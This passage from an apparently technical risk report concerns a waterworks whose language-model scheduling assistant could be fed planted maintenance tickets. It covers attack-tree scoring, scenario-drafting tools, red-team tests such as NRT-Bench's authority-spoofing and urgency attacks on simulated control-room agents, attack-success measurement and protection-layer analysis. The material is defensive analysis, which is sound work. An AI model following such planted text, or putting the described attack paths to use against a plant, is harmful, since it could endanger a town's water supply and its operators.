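The supplier's account, B, is rated the same except that the attacker has to wait for an open release, which makes the attack complexity high and lowers the score to 1.62. The injection step needs no privileges of its own, but it has no effect until an operator asks for a schedule, so it counts as requiring user interaction and also scores 2.84.

An OR node takes the highest score below it, because an attacker can choose the easiest option. AND and ordered AND nodes take the lowest, because the hardest step sets the difficulty. So

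E(path) = min(max(2.84, 1.62), 2.84) = 2.84.

The analyst adds the impact once, at the top of the tree, because adding it at each step would count the same harm several times. The ticket account might appear in several trees, and it is equally easy to misuse whether the result is an empty reservoir or a misleading shift summary.

CVSS divides impact into lost confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). For the empty reservoir, the analyst rates confidentiality at 0 and the other two as high, which is 0.56 each:

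impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)] = 6.42 × [1 − 1 × 0.44 × 0.44] = 5.18

Adding the path's 2.84 gives 8.02, and CVSS rounds up to 8.1, in its "high" band.

The same calculation ranks three of Eastmere's paths, each scored on its own.

| Path starts with | Precondition | Next step | Path | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ticket account | 2.84 | 2.84 | 2.84 | 8.1 |
| B: supplier's bulletin account | 1.62 | 2.84 | 1.62 | 6.8 |
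| Integrator's administrator account | 1.23 | 2.84 | 1.23 | 6.5 |

The order looks reasonable, but it should be read with the list of attackers, because the formula rates the step, not the attacker. The same step scores 2.84 for the former contractor, who already has a ticket account, and for an outsider, who would first have to steal one. The integrator's account comes last because it requires high privileges, but an attacker may still think it worth the effort if the integrator serves 20 utilities.

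None of the three scores includes the acceptance and duration steps. CVSS records whether a user has to act, but not how likely that user is to spot a bad schedule. The 8.1 therefore combines how easily an attacker can get a false schedule onto the operator's screen with the harm it would do if every later check failed.

### Three problems with the arithmetic

The calculation above uses the injection step's own complexity. Nagaraja and Bahsi instead use the complexity that most of the preconditions share, reasoning that if most of the ways in are easy, the attacker will probably have a stable position from which to continue. They count a tie as high complexity, which they call the conservative choice.

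Eastmere has a tie because A is low and B is high. Under the majority rule, the injection step falls to 1.62, which lowers the path's value and reduces the score from 8.1 to 6.8. But the attacker can use the ticket account instead of the supplier's, and the supplier's release schedule doesn't make a planted ticket harder to exploit.

Adding B to the tree also makes the system look safer, even though B is an additional way in. If the analyst then split A into two nodes, for current and former contractors, low complexity would have the majority again and the score would return to 8.1, although nothing at Eastmere had changed. The rule for ties is not conservative from a defender's point of view, because it produces the lower score.

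A simple repair is to score each precondition together with the execution step that follows from it, and only then take the highest result:

E(path) = max[min(A, injection after A), min(B, injection after B)]

Even if using B did make the injection harder, the calculation would give max[min(2.84, 2.84), min(1.62, 1.62)] = 2.84, and the score would stay at 8.1. The way the majority rule handles ties did not affect the original healthcare trees, because most preconditions were easy in every branch that had a family of them. It does matter when the same method is used to compare safeguards. If a path has two equally easy ways in and a safeguard makes one of them harder, the result is a tie, and the path may appear safer than it is.

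The second problem is scope, which CVSS treats as changed when a flaw in one component harms something that a different authority controls. Nagaraja and Bahsi keep it unchanged because all three of their goals lie within the healthcare assistant's own security domain. That choice is harder to defend at Eastmere, where the assistant belongs to the business network and the harm happens at the pumping station.

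If the analyst counts this as a change of scope, a different formula raises the impact from 5.18 to 5.76 and multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08. The ticket account's score also rises slightly to 3.11, but the injection step still sets the minimum at 2.84. The result is 1.08 × (5.76 + 2.84) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

| Complexity of the injection step | Scope | Score | CVSS band |
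|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | Unchanged | 8.1 | High |
| By majority rule | Unchanged | 6.8 | Medium |
| Its own | Changed | 9.3 | Critical |
| By majority rule | Changed | 8.0 | High |

The same attack on the same reservoir can thus be rated medium, high or critical, depending on the scoring convention. If a utility fixes critical findings within days and medium ones within months, its deadline would depend on that convention too. The analyst should choose one convention, write it down and apply it to every path.

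Leaving the CVSS impact out of the ranking is better still, because "high availability impact" could describe a town without water or an assistant offline for a day. The severity table already separates those cases by people affected, duration and cost, so the analyst can take the severity from that table and rank the paths to a given outcome by exploitability.

The third problem is that the minimum rule ignores the number of steps. A path with ten steps that each score 2.84 gets the same 8.1 as a path with two such steps, though the attacker has ten chances to fail or be noticed. Multiplying the scores would not help, because exploitability isn't a probability. An analyst can partly compensate by listing next to each score the number of steps and the number of separate accounts or organisations the attacker has to compromise.

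The maximum rule has a similar weakness. If Eastmere has two equally exposed ticket accounts and closes one, the score doesn't change, even though closing it was worthwhile.

### Does CVSS suit language models?

Nagaraja and Bahsi chose CVSS because security teams already use it and because its ratings come from a large public record of real flaws. Its four exploitability factors also fit the steps of a tree. Simpler scales are quicker to apply, but an analyst who rates a step "4 out of 5" usually can't point to a known vulnerability that got the same rating. Nagaraja and Bahsi used version 3.1 rather than version 4.0, which came out in 2023, because most of the flaws they needed were rated only in the older version.

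Nagaraja and Bahsi cite Bahar and Wazan's finding that CVSS factors vary too little to distinguish well between individual attacks on language models. Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the differences emerge once the attacks become steps in a longer path through the whole system.

Their results don't give that reply much support. Thirteen of the 15 paths they scored came out at 7.5, including prompt injection, a tampered model and an endless loop between tools. They attribute this to their choice of severe outcomes and of systems that attackers can reach over the network, with no safeguards in place yet. They add that the tree still shows where each path is weak, and that the scores spread out once safeguards are added.

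The formula itself accounts for much of the clustering. A step that an attacker can take over the network has only 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible combinations of complexity, privileges and user interaction. Needing an ordinary account and needing a user to act have the same weight, 0.62, so two of the 12 values are duplicates, leaving ten distinct values. Eastmere's ticket account and its injection step therefore both score 2.84, although one depends on a password and the other on an operator's question.

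CVSS 3.1 also has no factor for some unusual features of language models. Nagaraja and Bahsi mention requests that run up huge computing costs and agents that call each other in endless loops. For a plant, a more important omission is the variability of a model's answers. A planted ticket might work once in three attempts with one model and once in 300 with another, and an analyst could reasonably rate both "low complexity". Watson and colleagues' results also differed widely between models.

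The critics' objections to the numbers are valid, but the healthcare study's use of a tree is still sound. Eastmere can use exploitability for a first sort, which puts the ticket account ahead of the integrator's. When paths tie, as many will, the analyst should order them by who already has the access, how many steps remain, and how the actual model responds to planted text, none of which the formula includes. Version 4.0 has finer ratings for the conditions an attack needs and can take safety into account, so it may separate some of the ties. Nagaraja and Bahsi propose rescoring their trees with it, but haven't yet done so.

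### Software that drafts scenarios

An attack tree contains only the attacks its builders thought of, so several research groups have built software that drafts scenarios automatically. Two of these projects concern industrial control systems.

The user of the tool in Alfagham's thesis types a description, such as an employee with access to a company's chat system. The tool matches the description to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, then links that technique to others in later phases of an attack. To train the matching component, Alfagham expanded the catalogue's 78 descriptions into about 23,600 by recombining their phrases.

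The best models recognised 96% of techniques and 99% of past incidents in examples held back from training. On new descriptions written by chatbots, they recognised 85% of techniques and 76% of incidents. The chatbot results are the better guide, because the held-back examples were built from the same phrases as the training examples. But the chatbots were probably trained on the same public catalogue, so the models could do worse on a plant engineer's own wording.

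Generating a large number of scenarios is easy. Alfagham counts 72 techniques in 12 phases, and a scenario takes at most one technique from each phase. If the techniques were spread evenly, there would be six to choose from in each phase, plus the option of skipping it, so

possible scenarios = (6 + 1)¹² − 1 ≈ 13.8 billion.

The tool has to discard nearly all of them. It keeps those that resemble past incidents, and labels a scenario a "success" if the estimated match with one of 19 incidents is at least 85%. This filters out nonsense, but it measures resemblance to past incidents, not whether the attack would work at a particular plant. An attack through Eastmere's assistant would probably fail the test, because incidents such as Stuxnet and Bad Rabbit didn't involve anything like it.

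Reactions to the tool were mostly favourable. A cyber threat analyst found its output comparable to manual work and much faster to produce. In a separate survey, 80% of 20 experts considered the tool effective, but they had only watched a video demonstration. Alfagham concludes that operational use still requires an analyst.

In *AttackLLM*, Ahmed (2025) used language models for every step of devising attacks on SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use for security experiments. One model used recorded plant data and another used the design documents to infer rules that hold in normal operation, such as when a valve opens. A third agent checked the rules against the data. The models then proposed attacks that would violate the rules.

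The models produced 159 attacks across the plant's six stages, far more than the 36 that human experts had designed. Ahmed counts 120 of the 159 as validated. In the first stage, the models reproduced nine of the experts' ten attacks and added 20 new ones, many of which were slow changes or brief, irregular disturbances.

Ahmed compared the rules with the plant's design, the attacks with the experts' attacks, and one model's output with the other's. None of these comparisons involves running an attack on the plant, and two models with similar training can make the same mistake, so "validated" here means only that an attack is plausible on paper.

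Three of seven listed control rules also failed their check. Ahmed attributes this to the recordings, which contained no examples of the conditions those rules cover. That is probably right, but two of the three rules concern alarms at extreme tank levels, and the third stops the pumps when a tank is too full. Recordings of normal operation will seldom include these conditions, so this kind of check is weakest on the rules that matter most in an attack. There are also plainer errors. One alarm has a different threshold in the control code that the models extracted than in their list of rules.

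The larger limitation for Eastmere is that all the attacks target sensors, valves, pumps and the network, and none passes through an AI component. They could help the analyst think of physical outcomes and slow harms, but the analyst would still have to draw the branch with the ticket, the assistant and the operator.

Work in other fields suggests how much checking to expect. *SynAT* (2026) built attack trees from online discussions of software security, and 84.3% of its new trees were accepted into Huawei's knowledge base. *GARAGE* (2026) drafted attack graphs for four well-documented attacks on cars and found that experts still had to remove invented details. The system could always consult at least three other car attacks, so the test provides little evidence of how it would handle an attack unlike any before it. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), GPT-4o reduced one security exercise to a graph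 of four nodes that left out essential information, while the newer o3 model used six nodes and included everything essential. Reviewers of the four-node graph might approve every node without noticing what was missing.

*SoK* (2025), a study of sensor attacks on self-driving vehicles, recommends treating a model-generated graph as a first draft and checking each claim against its source. Its evidence is encouraging, but the researchers judged their own system's output. *ThreatForest* (2026), which uses several agents to write attack trees, is still collecting ratings from outside experts.

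At Eastmere, an engineer can check a drafted path in three stages. First, every step must follow an arrow on the data-flow diagram, which rules out any path in which the assistant writes directly to the PLC. Second, the physical outcome must agree with the reservoir calculation. Third, someone must show that each safeguard in the draft exists, because a model can invent safeguards, such as a low-level alarm, as well as attacks.

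These checks catch false paths but not missing ones. Ahmed could tell that the models had missed one of the experts' ten attacks only because the experts had already written their list. Eastmere's staff should sketch their own tree before they look at the software's, then compare the two. If they see the software's tree first, they are likely to spend the meeting correcting it and never think of the path it left out.

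The drafting tool also needs protection. The analyst has to give it the plant's diagram and list of safeguards to get useful suggestions, and it produces a ranked list of ways to cut off a town's water. Eastmere should find out where the model runs and who keeps its records before uploading the diagram or the list of safeguards.

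## Testing scenarios in simulation and exercises

Eastmere's attack tree ranks the contractor's ticket account as the easiest way in. It doesn't show how often a false ticket would change the pumping schedule, or how often an operator would accept the change. Eastmere can measure both, as long as it tests on copies of its systems and not on the ones that supply the town.

### Four kinds of test

The analyst can talk through a scenario with staff, attack the model in isolation, connect the model to a simulated plant, or connect it to real control hardware in a laboratory. The costs in the table are rough guesses for a small utility.

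| Test | What it shows | What it leaves out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Who would notice, whom they would call, which checks exist only on paper | How the assistant behaves | Half a day of staff time |
| Red-team test of the model alone | How often planted text changes the output | Whether anyone acts on it, and what the water does | Days of work and the fees for model calls |
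| Simulated plant | Whether bad output becomes physical harm, and how fast | Faults in the real controller, and anything missing from the simulation | Weeks to build and check |
| Hardware testbed | Whether the controller's limits and alarms work as configured | The full-size network and its customers | Months, equipment and specialists |

A tabletop exercise should usually come first, because it may show that the other tests aren't needed. The facilitator gives the control-room staff the evidence in the order they would see it, such as the schedule at ten in the evening, the reservoir level at midnight and a resident's phone call at seven. At each step, the staff say what they would do and where they would look. An engineer then confirms that every check they mentioned exists. The facilitator shouldn't reveal that the scenario involves an attack on the assistant, since staff who know this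 will distrust the schedule. Even so, people tend to describe the written procedure, so a tabletop is poor evidence of what a tired operator would do.

In a red-team test, testers play the attacker. Watson and colleagues red-teamed models alone, so their rates cover only the execution step of Eastmere's tree. If a planted ticket spoils the schedule in 30% of attempts and operators reject 90% of the spoiled schedules, only 3% of attempts reach the pumps.

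Eastmere could simulate how an attack would affect the water using EPANET, the US Environmental Protection Agency's free simulator for water networks. *HydroJEV* (2026) used EPANET to simulate attacks and equipment faults on a model network called C-Town, in hourly steps over 48 to 54 hours. Eastmere would need a model of its own network and shorter time steps. The study's software also replaced any event that had no physical effect within the simulated period. That is reasonable in a study of detection, which needs events to detect, but Eastmere should keep such events because discarding failed attacks would make the attack success rate too high.

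Most of the work in a simulation is building it and checking it against the plant, and running it then takes little computing time. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated each action that a language-model agent proposed for a small power grid, and each check took at most 30 milliseconds on one processor core.

A hardware testbed is worth its price when testers are unsure how the controller will behave. *PLCBench* (2026), which studies language models as attackers, warns that a valid write to a PLC may not affect the process, that the control logic may overwrite it, and that its effect may not last. The same warning applies when the model is the target. The testbed therefore has to include a process that responds to the controller, and testers should score the state of that process instead of counting accepted commands.

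Live equipment is unsuitable for any of these tests. A successful attack would cause the harm that Eastmere wants to prevent, and a failed one might still trip a pump. Testers also can't refill a real reservoir to the same level 300 times to repeat a trial. A planted ticket could get into the shift summaries and remain there after the test.

### NRT-Bench: a simulated control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a nuclear control room in which five language-model agents replace the whole crew: a senior operator with final authority, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator who can take only low-impact actions, and a safety adviser who reviews decisions. All five agents use the same model in each run.

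The attacker can send messages through four channels, which represent an outsider, someone posing as management or maintenance staff, a compromised supplier, and a compromised auxiliary agent whose output the crew may consult. A session lasts up to ten turns. After each turn, the attacker gets a short summary, including whether the message was blocked and how the crew responded, and can adapt the next message. The four families of attack are authority spoofing, urgency injection, gradual escalation, and attempts to extract hidden information.

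Fixed rules classify every action the crew proposes. They forbid some, such as disabling a safety system, and send the more consequential ones to a simulated approval desk. The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, including control of the nuclear reaction and removal of heat from the core. An attack succeeds if any of the six is lost, so no language model has to judge whether the crew's words sound dangerous. This removes a common source of error.

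In one experiment, Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded attack sessions against four models. In the other, they used an attacking model to write new messages for each of two models, with 574 valid sessions per model.

| Model running the crew | Recorded attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | Not tested |
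| Qwen3.5 35B | 11.4% | Not tested |

A utility choosing a model based on the recorded attacks might pick Claude Haiku, though the difference from GPT-5.4 mini is only 13 sessions against 17. Haiku did much worse with the new attacks.

Of the 149 recorded sessions, 50 defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues suggest that, because the failures were nearly disjoint, a panel of different models could block attacks that any one of them would let through. However, the pattern would look much the same if the four models failed independently at their measured rates. About 55 sessions would then defeat at least one model, and a session that defeated all four would be very unlikely. Each model also faced each session only once. A second run of the same model might have failed in different sessions, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from using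 different models rather than repeated runs of one.

The added defences had uneven effects. With ten optional guardrails switched on, such as two-person checks and tests of a sender's signature, GPT-5.4 mini's rate under new attacks fell from 27.1% to 20.2%, while Claude Haiku's rose slightly, from 36.4% to 38.5%. Adding the safety adviser had a more complicated effect.

| Plant at the start | Guardrails | GPT-5.4 mini, without → with adviser | Claude Haiku 4.5, without → with adviser |
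|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | None | 26.4% → 18.1% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Steady | All ten | 20.8% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Coolant leak | None | 23.6% → 40.3% | 40.8% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | All ten | 29.2% → 29.2% | 44.4% → 33.3% |

Lee and colleagues emphasise the steady plant with all ten guardrails, where the adviser nearly eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4 mini but appeared to make Haiku more vulnerable. In the logs, Haiku's adviser approved many requests from impostors that GPT's adviser vetoed, which may explain the difference. But Haiku resisted attacks better with the adviser in the other three settings, and with about 72 sessions in each cell, chance could easily account for the rise in successful attacks from 33.3% to 43.1%. The largest increase in the table was for GPT-5.4 mini during a coolant leak without guardrails, and that is one of eight comparisons.

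The experiment gives good evidence that a defence can work with one model and do little for another, and weaker evidence that it can do harm. Lee and colleagues want the largest effects repeated. Whether or not those effects hold up, Eastmere should test a safeguard with the model it will use.

### Which way the limits push the rate

NRT-Bench simulates an abstract plant with 14 variables that follow fixed rules. Its measured attack success rate is too high if slower physics or additional automatic protection would give a real crew time to recover, and too low if real alarms and faulty instruments would confuse the crew more than the simulated ones do. The rate is also lower because an attack counts as successful only if a safety function is lost, not if it is degraded.

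The approval desk is a set of rules that stands in for a human supervisor. A real supervisor might stop an action that the rules would approve, for example by phoning the plant manager to ask whether he sent the message. But a supervisor who is tired or under pressure could also approve an action that the rules would block. Tests with people are needed to find out which effect is larger.

The recorded attacks probably understate what a determined attacker could do, since they don't adapt to the target model. Lee and colleagues developed some of them against one model, which may raise the attack success rate for that model relative to the others. They also kept only sessions with at least three attacker turns, which probably removed some of the quickest successes, since nearly all successes came within three turns.

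For Eastmere, the feedback matters as well. A rate measured with feedback fits an insider better than an outsider, whose chances it would overstate.

### Runs without an attacker

Lee and colleagues treat unsafe actions that occur without an attack as a separate baseline, but report no rate for them. This is a serious gap because 94 of the 149 recorded sessions began with a coolant leak, which might cause the plant to lose a safety function even without an attack. The published figures suggest that the leak doesn't explain most of the losses. Gemma failed in about 11% of the steady sessions and 13% of those with a leak, while Qwen failed in about 15% and 10%, respectively. Running the same sessions with harmless messages would show how often the models fail without an attack.

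In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how much can go wrong without an attacker. They asked six language models to write controller programs for 100 tasks, such as gripping a product or coordinating several jobs that share equipment. They ran the programs on simulated machinery under 473 combinations of task and operating conditions. They scored completion and safety separately, because a program can finish the job but break a safety rule on the way.

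When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs directly, 83.96% of runs succeeded on easy tasks, 84.09% on medium ones and 24.51% on hard ones. Hard tasks involve independent jobs that compete for equipment, but they also differ in other ways, such as the number of signals, so competition isn't the only cause of the drop. In the hard motion-control tasks, 65% of the runs that reached the machinery broke a safety rule.

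Suppose a tester plants malicious text in the specifications for those tasks and then finds violations in 70% of runs. This looks like a devastating attack until the tester subtracts the runs that would have gone wrong anyway:

effect of the attack = rate with the attack − rate without it = 70% − 65% = 5 percentage points.

On the easy motion-control tasks, where fewer than 2% of runs had violations, nearly all of the 70% would be due to the attack. The same rate can therefore result from a weak attack on an unreliable component or a strong attack on a reliable one. Eastmere would respond differently to each, because better wording of the standing instructions might fix ordinary errors but shouldn't be relied on to stop an attacker.

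The control runs have to resemble the attack runs. If the attack adds a long ticket to the assistant's prompt, the control should add a harmless ticket of similar length on the same subject, because extra text alone can worsen an answer. PLCWorld's percentages aren't a suitable baseline for Eastmere because they concern controller code, and because Kim and colleagues haven't compared their simulated machinery with measurements from physical equipment.

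### What an attack success rate measures

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound because the rates measure different things. It likens this to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one.

One of their examples is a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method got 392 responses to each request and kept the one most likely to count as a success, while the second got a single response. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, then

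chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 1% and K = 392, this is 98%. Many attempts can make even a feeble attack look powerful.

The calculation matters at Eastmere because a ticket stays in the store. If a false ticket spoils 3% of schedules and the assistant retrieves it for three shifts a day, the chance of at least one bad schedule in a week is 1 − 0.97²¹, or 47%. This assumes that every false ticket works 3% of the time. If three tickets in a hundred always worked and the rest never did, the average would also be 3%, but the chance over a week would still be only 3%. Eastmere therefore needs the result for each ticket as well as the average.

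The method of judging success is another source of error. If a judge correctly recognises a share T of real successes and wrongly flags a share F of failures, the expected result is

measured rate = T × true rate + F × (1 − true rate).

If the true rate is 2%, T is 90% and F is 5%, the measured rate is 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%. That is more than three times the true rate, and most of the "successes" are mistakes. A program that searches for telltale text could make such mistakes when a model quotes a false claim to reject it. Kim and colleagues checked their judge by writing 542 programs with deliberate faults and confirming that it caught each fault under at least one operating condition. They also confirmed that it accepted correct programs. Eastmere could do the same with a few dozen schedules its engineers have labelled.

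A test can also miss an attack because of how it defines success. Zhou and colleagues attacked an agent that was trying to bring an overloaded grid back within its limits, and recorded no successes in 60 attempts. They counted an attack as successful if it left the grid worse than doing nothing would have, or if the agent falsely reported a recovery. Some of the attacks aimed only to stall the agent and could have done so without being counted, so they score recovery separately. At a waterworks, one outcome to prevent is the agent doing nothing while the reservoir drains.

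### Testbeds for AI agents

Eastmere can run most of its tests on its own computers. For work beyond that, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and AI agents in power systems and OT. The department's cybersecurity office, CESER, developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and announced it in July 2026.

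Stormbreaker supports two approaches. In *configuration transfer*, the tester changes one or more components, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measures the effect. Eastmere might keep the tickets and instructions fixed while switching to the supplier's newer model. In *limit discovery*, the tester makes a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. Eastmere could add tickets that support the same false claim, one at a time, and record how many it takes to make the model fail.

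Stormbreaker extends an earlier testbed, Mjölnir. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), Mjölnir's users upload a model, run adversarial tests on it and compare its robustness with that of other models. This comparison is enough for choosing a model, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and surroundings, which Stormbreaker lets the tester vary.

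Neither announcement gives test results or prices. Both are aimed mainly at the energy sector, so a water utility should ask whether the testbed can represent its process before planning around it. According to Certrec, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wants to have grid operators try control-room AI in a test environment.

### Eastmere's test plan

Eastmere tests a copy of the assistant with the same model version, standing instructions and search index. The copy can reach the supplier's cloud model but has no connection to the plant or the real ticket store.

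| Part of the plan | Eastmere's choice |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The schedule takes a full simulated reservoir below its low limit within one shift |
| Attack runs | 60 different false tickets, five runs each |
| Matched controls | 300 runs with a harmless ticket in place of each false one |
| Honest controls | 20 true reports of pumps out for repair, five runs each |
| Stopping rule | Complete every planned run, unless test material escapes |
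| Records | Everything needed to repeat or rescore a run |

The simulation assumes that the operator accepts every schedule, so the result shows what would happen if operator review failed. At a demand of 900 cubic metres an hour, a full reservoir reaches its lower limit within eight hours if the average inflow is below 900 − 4,500 ÷ 8 = 337.5 cubic metres an hour. An engineer can check a schedule against this figure before running the full simulation, which accounts for varying demand. The low-demand version of the attack, which needs two false schedules in a row, has a separate test.

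The matched controls show how often the assistant produces a dangerous schedule without the attack. If 36 of 300 attack runs and 6 of 300 matched controls produce one, the attack raises the rate by 10 percentage points. The honest controls show whether the assistant still acts on genuine tickets. An assistant that ignored every ticket would always resist the attack, but it would also schedule dismantled pumps.

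Five runs of one ticket provide less information than one run each of five tickets, because the repeated runs share the same wording. In PLCWorld, for example, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62.65% of 1,419 runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 60% to 65%, but Kim and colleagues accounted for repeated use of the same 100 tasks and got 55% to 70%.

The number of different tickets is therefore the safer basis for Eastmere's uncertainty. It matters most if no attack succeeds, since zero successes doesn't mean zero risk. Zhou and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0 to 6% for their 60 failed attacks. Their method, the Wilson interval, has a simple upper end when there are no successes:

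upper limit = 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84).

For 60 tickets, the limit is 6%. Using all 300 runs would give 1.3%, which is too optimistic if some wordings work and others don't. Eastmere would need about 190 different tickets to bring the limit down to 2%, and even then the result would apply only to tickets like those it tested.

The analyst fixes the number of runs in advance. A team that stops at its first success will overstate the success rate, and if it keeps rewriting tickets until one works, the result reflects how long it kept trying. Testing stops early only for safety, for example if test text appears in the real ticket store or the copied assistant turns out to have a route to the plant.

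Real attackers keep trying, so persistence is still worth testing. After the planned runs, Eastmere gives a tester two days to adapt the tickets to the assistant's replies. It reports the best result separately, with the number of attempts. The team that later tunes the safeguards shouldn't see all the original tickets, so that some remain unseen for a fair retest.

Testing whether operators would accept a false schedule requires real operators. Eight operators each review 25 schedules, two of them false, on a training copy of the SCADA screen. They know that the exercise tests the screens and procedures and that managers won't use it to judge them, but not how many schedules are false. If they accept 4 of the 16 false schedules, the estimated acceptance rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 50%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is better evidence than the 196 real schedules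 they accepted. Operators are probably more alert in an exercise than at the end of a night shift, so the true rate could be higher.

For every run, Eastmere keeps the model version, settings, instructions, ticket, retrieved passages, schedule, simulated reservoir levels and score. It also keeps excluded runs and the reasons for excluding them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that analysts often can't correct a flawed comparison afterwards unless somebody logged the individual results. A cloud model may change during the test, so the analyst repeats 20 of the control runs at the end and compares them with the first set. The false tickets that worked could be used in a real attack, so Eastmere stores them under the same restrictions as its plant passwords.

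## Estimating how often an attack would succeed

Eastmere's tests show how often a false ticket spoils the schedule and how often an operator accepts a spoiled one. To turn these results into a yearly frequency, the analyst also needs the number of attempts a year, the share of them that reach the assistant, and the chance that nobody corrects the mistake before the reservoir runs low. Then

events per year = attempts per year × P(reaches the assistant) × P(alters the advice) × P(operator accepts it) × P(nobody corrects it).

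The first input is a frequency, and the others are probabilities conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For example, P(operator accepts it) is the chance that the operator accepts a false schedule already on the screen. CVSS scores aren't probabilities, so they don't belong in the chain.

| Step | Invented input | Events per year that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to plant false material | 0.5 a year | 0.5 |
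| The material reaches the assistant | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| It alters the assistant's advice | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| The operator accepts the advice | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 0.1 | 0.0003 |

The result is 0.0003 events a year, or about one every 3,300 years. At 600,000 euros an event, the expected loss is 180 euros a year.

### When the checks share a source

Suppose the operators check the schedule against the last shift summary, not against the pump status in SCADA. The same assistant drafted the summary, perhaps from the same false ticket. If the summary also lists both large pumps as out for repair, a schedule with one small pump looks right. The probability of acceptance might rise to 0.8. The next operator inherits the summary too, so the probability that nobody corrects the mistake might rise to 0.5:

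0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.006 a year.

That is about one event every 170 years and an expected loss of 3,600 euros a year. Both the frequency and the loss are 20 times the earlier figures, although the attacker and the ticket are the same.

Multiplying the probabilities still works here, as long as each one fits the situation. An acceptance rate measured in an exercise where operators had the SCADA screen open would not be valid for a control room where they rely on the summary. A shared data source can also badly undermine a check. In Xia's grid study, a safety check that used the same corrupted data as the AI agent approved 95% of unsafe requests.

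### Layers-of-protection analysis

Process engineers have a standard method for this kind of calculation, called layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA). Companies developed it in the 1990s as a simplified method based on order-of-magnitude estimates, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The analyst picks one accident scenario, estimates how often its initiating event occurs, and multiplies that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failing when needed. If the resulting accident frequency is above the company's target, the plant needs another layer.

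For Eastmere, the initiating event is a false schedule on the operator's screen, at a frequency of 0.015 a year. The layers of protection are the operator's review and the later correction. If Eastmere's target is no more than 0.001 events a year (another invented figure), the scenario meets the target at a frequency of 0.0003 a year but exceeds it at 0.006.

Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, derive the underlying formula:

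expected events = frequency of the initiating event × probability that all the layers fail together.

The derivation doesn't require initiating events to arrive at random, which helps with attacks because they often come in campaigns. But the second term is the probability that the layers fail together. An analyst can calculate it by multiplying the layers' separate failure probabilities only if the layers are independent.

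LOPA has strict rules about what counts as a layer. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) requires each layer to be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, capable of stopping the accident, kept in working order, and proven to have the failure probability the analyst claims. AIChE's list of attributes also includes access security and management of change. Both matter more when the cause is an attack, because an attacker may be able to switch a layer off.

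A layer also has to be complete, which Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, summarises as "detect – think – do". A low-level alarm at Eastmere only detects. Someone still has to work out what is wrong and start a pump, and the pump has to run. If the alarm fails 5% of the time, the operator 10% and the pump 2%, the layer fails with probability

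1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.16,

so an analyst who counted only the operator would put it too low, at 0.1.

Chambers, who worked at the laboratory of Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, reports that HSE would give no credit for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor or has other demands on their time. Process Improvement Institute reports that some companies go further and give no credit to any human layer of protection, partly because human error rates are hard to estimate.

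Without credit for either human check, Eastmere's figure would be 0.015 a year. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* explains that assuming independence may be too optimistic, but ignoring a partly dependent layer is pessimistic. The 0.006 figure falls between these two approaches because it assumes operators who read a false summary still catch some false schedules. Until Eastmere has tested that assumption, 0.015 is the safer figure.

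These rules are hard to follow in practice. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 real studies of fuel storage tanks. HSE had collected them after an overfilled petrol tank led to the explosion at the Buncefield depot in 2005. Many of the studies failed to show that their layers were independent, and the same level gauge or controller often appeared in more than one layer. In 11 of the 15, both alarm layers depended on an operator's response. Most studies gave that response a failure probability of 0.1, taken from a standard without evidence from the site. Eastmere's 0.1 for late correction is invented, so it has no better support.

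One company's study counted the automatic tank gauge as a possible cause of the overfill but also claimed credit for the gauge's alarms as a protection layer. It also multiplied the risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for the fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together these two factors made the risk look ten times smaller, and Chambers and colleagues rejected both.

Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a US oversight body, found a related mistake in two systems at a nuclear waste plant. In both, the failure of a protection layer could itself start the accident it was meant to prevent. Eastmere would repeat the mistake if it used the pumping assistant to warn operators about low reservoir levels and then counted the warning as protection against the assistant's own bad schedules.

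LOPA also treats one initiating event at a time. In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, Chambers describes the practice of analysing each cause separately and designing for the most demanding one. But Eastmere needs the total frequency, so the analyst has to add the frequencies of all the paths. If false bulletins contribute 0.0002 events a year and the integrator's account contributes 0.0001, the total doubles from 0.0003 for tickets alone to 0.0006.

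### Common-cause failure

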